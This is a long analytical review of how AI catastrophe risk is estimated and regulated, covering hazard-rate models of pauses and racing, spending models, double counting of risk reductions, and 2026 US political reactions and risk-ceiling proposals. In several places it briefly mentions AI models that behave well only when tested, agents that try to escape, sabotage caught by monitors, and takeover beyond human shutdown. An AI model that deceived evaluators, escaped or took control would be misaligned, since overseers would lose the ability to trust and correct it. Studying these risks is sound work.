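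The models also forecast a higher risk if progress is fast. When they assumed that AI capabilities in six months' time would be at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. We can't infer from this how much a speed limit would help, because rapid progress may come with other dangers, such as fiercer competition, that a speed limit wouldn't remove. The launch paper also includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policies. AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the things it has yet to prove it can do.

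AIRO also covers much smaller disasters. Harford considers this an advantage because we can observe small losses and might learn about large ones from them. If AI incidents that kill 1,000 people turn out to be twice as common as the models predicted, we should trust their forecasts of larger disasters less.

Extrapolating from small losses to large ones is much harder. Suppose AI incidents killing at least 1,000 people happen once every two years. The table shows how often one would kill 800 million people, depending on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger.

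| Incidents ten times as deadly are | Chance per year of one that kills 800 million |
|---|---|
| 3 times rarer | 0.08% |
| 5 times rarer | 0.004% |
| 10 times rarer | 0.00006% |

It would take many incidents to tell these rates apart, and the answer changes by a factor of more than 1,000 depending on which rate is used. The method works for asteroids because large and small ones are the same kind of object, but an AI takeover may not be a larger version of an AI accident. AIRO's thresholds also make the extrapolation harder, because they combine deaths, illness and money. A cyberattack that does $220 billion of damage but kills nobody counts the same as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

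A measure's effect on small losses may also mislead us about its effect on the risk of catastrophe. A rule that makes companies test their products more thoroughly could prevent nine accidents in ten but do nothing about a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers have some practice at estimating losses without past cases. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has asked them to price a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI. One team writes detailed stories of disasters, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much it would cost. For each story,

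expected loss per year = frequency × average loss when it happens.

The teams add up the probabilities of the stories and revise the total as they write and assess more of them. An estimate based only on past events would leave out everything that hasn't happened yet. Having different people write the stories and estimate their probabilities should also reduce exaggeration, because an underwriter can judge a terrifying story to be almost impossible.

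The method represents a safety measure as a different turn in the story. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues then add a rule that such a request triggers a search of laboratories and perhaps a warning to passengers. The underwriters would price the story again with the rule in place. If the attack originally had a frequency of once in 200 years and a cost of $20 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. If the rule made it once in 500 years and $15 billion, the loss would be $30 million a year, giving a remaining fraction of 0.3. (These figures are invented, since *Dark Speculation* doesn't price the example.)

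A story like this makes each assumption easier to challenge. Someone who thinks 0.3 is too optimistic can point to the step where the terrorist would use a model that nobody monitors. But the fraction applies to expected losses, which can differ from the fraction for p(doom). A measure that prevents most subway attacks could greatly reduce total losses without changing the chance of extinction.

Extinction fits the method badly in other ways. The average loss must be finite for the mathematics to work, so someone has to put a finite value on the loss of humanity. In the basic model, disasters also occur at random, but a misaligned AI might choose a harmful action because nobody had imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest keeping some stories secret from AI systems. They also warn against banning AI just because someone can write a story in which the world ends.

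In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would probably be most useful for attacks and infrastructure failures, because underwriters can compare these with related losses.

### Counting the same reduction twice

A good estimate of a remaining fraction can still mislead if the risk it multiplies already includes the measure. The 1.25% in the biological study may include some chance that companies and governments would adopt the safeguards anyway. Suppose the experts thought this was as likely as not. If *B* is the risk without the safeguards, then

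1.25% = 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × *B*,

so *B* is 2.1%. The true remaining fraction is 0.4/2.1, or about 0.19, which makes the safeguards look better than 0.32 does. But a government can't multiply 1.25% by 0.19 and promise a risk of 0.24%. Guaranteeing the safeguards would bring the risk to 0.4%, because the 1.25% already counts half of their benefit.

The same problem affects forecasts of catastrophe from any cause involving AI. In a single survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely an AI catastrophe is and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. A panellist who expects restrictions soon and thinks they will work should already have lowered their forecast of catastrophe.

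Several groups can also claim credit for the same reduction. The study's summary gives only the combined effect of model safeguards and DNA screening, a fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Suppose that safeguards alone would reduce the risk to 0.8% and screening alone would reduce it to 0.6%.

| | Reduction if it comes first | Reduction if it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models | 0.45 points | 0.20 points | 0.325 points |
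| DNA screening | 0.65 points | 0.40 points | 0.525 points |
| Sum | 1.10 points | 0.60 points | 0.85 points |

If AI companies and DNA companies each report how much their measure would reduce the risk alone, their claims add up to 1.10 points, but the risk fell by only 0.85. If each reports how much its measure added to the other's, 0.25 points of the reduction are credited to neither. The Shapley value, a method from economics, averages each measure's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, so the shares add up to the total reduction.

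That is a fair way to share credit, but a government choosing what to do next should ignore it. If AI companies already have good safeguards, screening will remove 0.40 points, whatever its average share.

Credit for passing a law is even easier to count more than once. Suppose a law reduces risk by half a percentage point and would have failed without all three of its backers: a campaign group, a think tank and a senator. Each can truthfully say that the risk would be half a point higher without them, so a donor who adds up their claims will get 1.5 points. But if another think tank would have drafted the same bill a week later, the first one made almost no difference to the risk, even though it did all the drafting.

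### What would turn judgments into estimates

For biological attacks, researchers could obtain much of the missing data. The effect of DNA screening depends on how many orders it covers, how many dangerous orders it catches and how many blocked attackers find another way. If screening covers 80% of orders and catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them, and 30% of blocked attackers succeed by another route, it removes

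0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

of the risk from that kind of attack. Regulators can count the orders, and authorised testers can place disguised ones to measure the catch rate. The share who find another route is harder to measure, but red teams could try to get round the screening under supervision.

A laboratory trial could test model safeguards directly by adding a third group, so that novices have either no LLM, a protected one or an unprotected one. The trial would need to be bigger than Active Site's, with about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Researchers would also have to repeat it as models improve.

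The best evidence on rules for companies would come from introducing the rules at different times for different companies. If a regulator doesn't have enough inspectors to audit every developer at once, it could choose which to audit first by lottery, then compare their incidents with those of developers not yet audited. Frontier developers are too few for this to work well with them alone, but the lottery could also include the many companies that build products on their models. Each company would have to report how many incidents it had and how much people used its systems.

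Forecasters could help estimate how much each measure reduces the risk if someone checked their conditional forecasts. Before regulators decided which of many minor rules to adopt, the forecasters would predict the incident rate with and without each rule. Only one of the two predictions could be checked, since each rule is either adopted or not, so it would take dozens of rules to show whether the forecasters could judge a policy's effect.

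*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI systems read-only access to the leading companies' code, training runs and research notes to forecast the chance of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. With this access, their forecasts could account for safeguards that companies don't make public. Because the deadlines are short, outsiders could soon start scoring the forecasts of the milder events.

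For loss of control, even good data might not change many minds about the total risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters spent 25 to 100 hours each trying to find the source of their disagreement. When forecasters from the two sides were paired, the median pair's estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found that would resolve by 2030 should narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Researchers may therefore measure how much a monitor reduces sabotage long before people agree on how much sabotage contributes to p(doom).

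## How time, competition and cost change the calculation

Multiplying remaining fractions works when each measure removes a share of a fixed total risk. A pause or slowdown is harder to include because it changes both the size of the danger and how long people face it. Economists who study the pace of AI development therefore use a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.

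### Adding up hazard over time

A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H),

or about 11% in this case. It is a little below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in December only if none happened earlier in the year. The gap widens as risks grow. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and *H* has no upper limit.

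A measure that halves the hazard in every month would lower the cumulative hazard *H* from 1.39 to 0.69, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. Halving the probability itself would give 37.5%. Multiplying hazards is therefore a third way to combine measures, besides multiplying risks and multiplying odds. Five measures that would each alone cut a 20% risk to 16% would together cut it to 6–7% under all three methods. From a baseline of 99%, the same five would leave a risk of 32% if risks multiply, 74% if hazards multiply and 96% if odds multiply.

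Multiplying hazards makes sense when danger comes from many separate chances for disaster and each measure stops a fixed share of them. This roughly describes a company whose AI agents might try to escape on any given day. Multiplying makes less sense if nearly everything depends on a single fact, such as whether the first superintelligence shares our aims.

### Time in use and steps forward

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of hazard. *State hazard* comes from using a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

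Suppose that a series of new models carries a total step hazard of 0.1, and that having models in use adds a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If developers finish the series in 10 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the risk of catastrophe is 18%. If they take 20 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the risk is 26%. Slowing down increases the risk in this example because developers take all the same steps and people spend longer with dangerous models.

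The extra months help only if someone uses them to make the models safer. Gan represents this with a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of every later model. An early pause can therefore be very valuable, because the models in use are still weak and the knowledge protects everyone through all the later steps. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 while people wait, and multiplies the rest by 0.356, so

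0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 ≈ 0.51,

which is a 40% risk instead of 75%. The 40% is an assumption, though. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce it.

A late pause can do harm. In this scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, and pausing at about month 16 or later raises the risk if the lab keeps devoting its usual share of computing power to safety. By then the model in use is already very dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

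In one of Gan's examples, if safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the computing power for capability research raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, but a year's pause at the start lowers it by almost 5. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This result assumes that taking a step twice as fast doesn't make it more dangerous, but people who worry about a sudden leap after a pause think it would.

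### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a *risk ceiling*, which caps the hazard in any month, and a deadline, which stops any capability from arriving more than 12 months late. The deadline stands for a rival who would overtake a slower developer.

The inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the example, full-speed progress takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually everything, and the chance of irreversibly losing control over that period is 75%. Gan describes these figures as judgments, not estimates.

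The ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times as high, and bringing it down to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months the lab has, including the permitted delay.

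This is less comfortable than it sounds, because the lab also has to build the models. The 2.9-month figure depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take more than 30 months and no policy can satisfy both promises.

Gan offers one plan that could work. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops models on the original schedule, a year late, and customers get nothing until month 30. Because computing power quadruples during the year's delay, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety.

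| Lowest plausible productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumed value) | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Risk left at that productivity | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, by the plan above | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with only 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

The comparison between a 75% risk at full speed and an 8% risk with the plan depends on assumed inputs. Gan fitted the productivity figure to the AI Futures Project's guess that outside safety assessments and a government cap would cut the risk to 40%, and treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause. Someone who thinks researchers would learn much less in that year would expect a much smaller benefit.

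The plan also assumes that lessons from weak models still protect people from strong ones. Gan tests this with a simpler 12-month pause, during which the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. If all the knowledge carries over, the pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and the best time for it is the start. If half the knowledge becomes useless by the end, but as models improve safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to pause is after about nine months, and the risk falls only to 27%. This fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

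If safety research makes less progress than expected, a pause of fixed length still ends on the same date, and people bear the extra risk. A risk ceiling instead delays development until the models are safe enough. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, by 52 months. A government that fears a rival may not be willing to wait that long.

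A monthly ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk, either. A hazard of 0.049 in each of 30 months would give a total risk of 77%. The total in Gan's plan is much lower, at 8%, because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

### Smaller sacrifices

A less drastic option is to move some computing power to safety without delaying anything. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts with a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator lets the lab take 11.5% of the value of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' service.

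Using this allowance early works best. The lab starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. A steady safety share of about 15%, with the same loss to customers, lowers it only to 58%. Starting early works better because knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less when the models they go without are weaker.

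If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early spending lowers it to 14%. These figures are also conditional on the same borrowed judgments about risk and the same fitted productivity. The policy leaves about 51% of the cumulative *hazard* in both cases, but the remaining fraction of the *probability* is 0.68 from the higher baseline and 0.55 from the lower one. A remaining fraction of the probability calculated from one baseline may therefore be wrong at another. In a model like this, an analyst should multiply the hazards first and convert to a probability at the end.

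Whether safety research should take its computing power from customers depends on what happens to the computing power used for development once development finishes. If customers could use all of it immediately, a delay would deprive them of a lot, so it is better to take computing power from them and keep development on schedule. If they couldn't, it is better to take some or all of the computing power from capability research, even though this slows it. Either way, a regulator would need to distinguish safety research from capability research, which can be difficult because some work advances both.

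### Why developers race

In both of those papers, a single lab follows the rule, but real developers have competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

Two things make each lab go faster than would be best for the three together. It bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, and it wins more business if it arrives first. With safety research fixed at 5% of computing power, the model gives these results:

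| | Length of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow a common rule that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The last row uses the same 12-month limit as the plan that left an 8% risk. The main difference is that the labs in this row keep spending 5% on safety, while the plan puts nearly everything into it. A year reduces risk far more when a lab uses it for safety research.

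Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't fully replace a speed limit, though. Gan finds that requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would lower the risk only to about 54% if the labs kept racing. One lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a rule for all three, because the other two slow only part of the way.

Whether the contest to be first matters more than the shared danger depends on which of the two Gan removes first. The same problem arises when dividing credit for one reduction in risk between two safety measures. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes less than half. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would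 choose to race at the assumed speed, so the model helps explain a race that we already believe is happening but isn't independent evidence of one.

Companies might also restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

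If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, so a lot depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival can respond.

A safeguard's value depends partly on how it changes competition between firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain. But making it less dangerous for firms to get ahead of safety research makes that pace harder to sustain and, through a strategic form of risk compensation, could tip two cautious firms into a race.

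### How much to spend

A government also has to decide how much to spend on AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

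Money may not be able to buy that safety, so Jones adds a formula for what it does buy:

extinction risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *x* is the share of GDP spent each year, and α is how effective the spending is. The first term is the risk that remains however much is spent. The second term follows the product formula, since each extra 1% of GDP removes the same share of the removable risk that is left.

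In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and money can remove half of it. Spending equal to one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, which makes α about 6.9. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The risk falls to

0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93 × 0.158) ≈ 0.67%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including baseline risks from 0% to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs the best share was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. Giving weight to one more generation raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

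These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000. The model seems to compare the value of the rest of a person's life with one year's lost consumption instead of ten. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten. The 15.8% share would then apply to someone who puts the baseline risk at 10%, and someone who puts it at 1% should spend nothing unless spending reduces the risk more than Jones assumes.

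The approach is still useful because it makes people state how effective they think the spending is. But the answer depends heavily on p(doom) and on how effective the spending actually is, which nobody has measured.

### What price would be too high?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to remove the danger completely. They factor p(doom) into the chance that someone builds AI able to do all economically valuable work (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄):

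p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets about 19%. The second term adds time to the calculation, because this kind of failure might come decades after the takeover.

Suppose the takeover happens and brings a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid these two risks. With a 3% discount rate and an economy growing at 30% a year, the planner would give up about 25%.

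This figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, and the model doesn't include any way for spending to do that. It wouldn't justify a programme that cost 10% of consumption and removed only a tenth of the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They may well be right, since current spending is close to zero as a share of the economy, but their conclusion also needs evidence that more money would reduce the risk.

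They also ask how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept for 30% growth instead of the usual 1.75%. The answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with θ.

| θ | Value of extra consumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every doubling is worth the same | 45% |
| 1.5 | Falls faster, so there is a limit to how good life can get | 0.28% |
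| 2 | Falls faster still | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals treat risk. Those estimates come from ordinary choices about money, though, and it's unclear whether the same number should apply to a gamble with everyone's life. Two people who agree on p(doom) could disagree about whether to build the technology because one sets θ at 1 and the other at 1.5.

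### Growing out of danger

Economic growth may change the risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that we may live in a "time of perils", when we are advanced enough to threaten ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Jones notes the surprising implication that it may be best to speed up growth to get through this period sooner.

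In the model Growiec and Prettner describe, the hazard rises with consumption and falls as society spends more of its output on safety. People who are already rich gain little from consuming more but still have their lives to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety, and the hazard first rises and then falls.

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year until society becomes rich enough to be safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster growth shortens it to 50 years, the total risk is under 10%. The argument for faster growth is strongest when risk accumulates over time, as state hazard does, and when stagnation isn't safe.

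It doesn't follow that AI companies should hurry. Gan points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as moving in a single direction, so they study only its speed. A lab can also move effort from capability to safety, so the better question is which kind of progress to speed up. The safety spending also has to happen, and Growiec and Prettner warn that a lack of coordination could prevent it. Developers in a race are a good example.

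### If later risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that cutting this century's risk barely changes cumulative risk if the risk stays high in later centuries. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, its chance of surviving them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that chance to 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or about 12.1%, so extinction within a thousand years is still about 88% likely.

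Halving this century's risk adds surprisingly little to humanity's expected future, however far ahead we look. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, humanity will survive four more full centuries on average. Halving the risk in the first century alone raises this to 4.5. The gain would be the same half a century if the constant risk were 2% or 50%. So a high p(doom) doesn't by itself make reducing the risk more valuable to someone who cares about the very long run, because it is also a reason to expect a short future.

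The usual reply is that the risk may fall after a dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries if it survives this one. Halving this century's risk then adds about 100 centuries on average, 200 times the gain when the risk stays at 20%. The objection is also much weaker for measures with lasting effects. If the same safeguards halved the risk in all ten centuries of the first example, the chance of survival would rise from 10.7% to about 35%.

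It is uncertain whether AI risk would fall like this. Gan assumes that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors, and so counts no hazard after the 18-month development period. That is a reasonable hope, but the estimate depends heavily on it. In a variant of the computing-power model where the final system stays dangerous and becomes safer only as knowledge grows, Gan finds that 82% of the hazard comes after development ends. Growiec and Prettner's second route to doom, in which an AI's goals go wrong decades later, would also keep the risk from falling quickly.

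Thorstad's objection applies to arguments that depend on a vast future. It doesn't weaken the case for protecting people alive today, since a catastrophe this century would kill them regardless of the risk next century.

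## How policy proposals and rules use factored risk estimates

Economists can build p(doom) into models of spending and delay. In politics, some people simply cite a high p(doom) as a reason to act. Policy researchers compare conditional risks, with and without each policy, to decide which policy is best. A law could also set a limit on estimated risk and require companies above it to slow down or stop.

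These uses need different amounts of evidence. A non-negligible risk may be enough to justify doing something. Comparing policies requires an estimate of how much each one helps. A legal limit also requires a number for each company, which must be defensible if the company's lawyers challenge it.

### A reason to act

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger backed Coxon and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Two days later, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

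Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes a wide range of proposals:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill written with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would make developers build a human-activated "kill switch" into every AI system.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
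- Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade would justify any of these measures if it worked, so the figure doesn't help anyone choose between them. Choosing requires an estimate of how much of the risk a kill switch or a ban would remove, and Solender doesn't report any lawmaker offering one. Moran, whose name is on the kill-switch bill, responded to the same warning by asking for "prudent policymaking" because "we need AI to flourish".

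Several of the ideas were older than the warning, which mainly gave their sponsors a better chance of being heard. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that assesses and monitors AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators' letter cited recent cases of swarms of AI agents hacking public websites and systems. These hacks are probably a better argument in Congress than Hubinger's 10%, because a senator who rejects that estimate can still check that the hacks happened.

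President Trump rejected the warning. Asked by reporters about concerns that AI could cause human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed with Trump by phone that there was too much alarmism. A Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", but supported a select committee because it would save the lawmaker's staff from having to learn so much about AI.

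None of them is reported to have given a probability. Trump said he worried that losing the AI race to China would put the United States in "a very bad position". This is a claim about conditional risk, because it concerns what happens if America slows down and China doesn't. Weighing it requires comparing that danger with the danger of continuing at full speed.

The House did very little before the November elections. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and members were due to leave for a six-week recess.

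The White House moved further than Trump's posts suggested it would, so an administration can evidently adopt safety measures without accepting anyone's p(doom). Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

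### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project had already written a more detailed plan. According to Axios' *First look*, Vice President JD Vance read the group's first essay, *AI 2027*, and in July 2026 the group proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August, offers four options for what the United States could do alone.

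| Option | Rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve outside customers | That no computing power goes into training |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers, and at least 25% goes to safety research that the company publishes | How the company divides its computing power |
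| Older models only | A company may use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models help with research |
| Risk ceiling | A company must keep its existential risk below a limit, such as 1% a month | The company's whole case for being safe |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk ceiling, using either the shares or the older-models rule in between. The government could order a pause almost immediately. A risk ceiling would be the best option if regulators ran it well, but it would take the longest to prepare.

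The publishing requirement addresses a problem that Gan's models also raise, that regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that used this computing power to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. However, the company may keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions for secret code, and raise the share once the system works.

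The nine-month rule requires a wait about twenty times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. It has the unusual advantage of slowing a company down only a little if the people worried about rapid self-improvement are wrong. A nine-month-old model is nearly as useful for research as a new one when progress is slow, but it is far behind when progress is very fast, and the rule then slows the company down a lot. Someone with a low p(doom) could therefore accept the rule.

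### Where 1% a month comes from

The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk ceiling with the example that Gan borrowed, in which assessors estimate a 75% risk of AI takeover over 18 months at full speed. They think a ceiling could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three frontier companies, that is an average of roughly 1% a month for each.

The calculation is probably as follows. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴, which has to be 60%:

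r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%.

The same calculation for the 75% risk gives about 2.5% a month for each company, so the ceiling would have to cut each company's monthly risk by more than 60% to bring the total down to 40%. Companies could incur less risk early on and more later. If each incurred 0.4% a month for the first nine months, it could incur about 1.5% a month for the last nine.

If the example is read as a comparison of policies, the ceiling would lower the risk by 35 percentage points, to about 0.53 of what it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project makes a single judgment about the whole system of regulation, rather than multiplying separate estimates for monitoring, audits and slower progress.

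The calculation also assumes that development still takes 18 months, although the ceiling is supposed to slow it down. If development took 30 months and each company incurred 1% in every one of them, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a limit of about 0.57% a month. A new competitor also raises the total. Four companies, each at 1% a month for 18 months, create a total risk of about 52%. Gan's analysis of risk ceilings likewise found that a monthly limit doesn't guarantee a low total. A regulator who cares about the total should probably cap the risk for the whole industry over the whole period, and reduce every company's share when another joins.

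The AI Futures Project chose a 40% ceiling on the chance of AI takeover to illustrate what the United States might achieve without cooperation from other countries, though no one there considers that level of risk safe. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how long those companies can wait. The United States could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up.

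The effect of the ceiling also depends on the assessors' views about AI. If they thought that development at full speed carried a total risk of 10% instead of 75%, they would estimate each company's risk at about 0.2% a month, and a 1% ceiling would never slow any company down. Congress could therefore pass a risk ceiling without settling the argument about p(doom), but that argument would continue in disputes over who gets to be an assessor.

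### Who would assess the risk

Under this plan, the government would appoint several independent organisations as assessors and require companies to give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk that a company's operations will create over a future period. The government would then take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because the government could not fine a company after an irreversible takeover.

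An average like this can depend heavily on one assessor. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3% a month. The average is 1.2%, so the company has to slow down. If the third assessor lowers their estimate to 2%, the average falls to about 0.87% and the company can carry on. Trying to persuade that assessor would be cheaper for the company than making its models safer.

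The assessors also need to agree on what they are predicting. An AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, and the AI Futures Project gives examples of early and late ones that could count as the point of no return. A late example is the death of more than a billion people, but governments may have lost the power to intervene well before then. An early example is when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre. Using this definition would give an earlier warning, but people may find it harder to agree that this point is irreversible.

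METR already examines frontier companies, and in October Anthropic agreed to let it independently assess the company's models and safety practices. METR is the most obvious candidate for the job, but the METR risk report that the AI Futures Project discusses contains no numerical risk estimates, so METR would have to start producing them.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. The estimates would be subjective, and the system would fail without competent assessors whose opinions the government took seriously. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and an institution that can resist this pressure is hard to build. A bad version might also displace simpler rules that are harder to manipulate. Because the ceiling rewards companies for keeping risk low in the near term, they might neglect alignment research that takes years to produce results.

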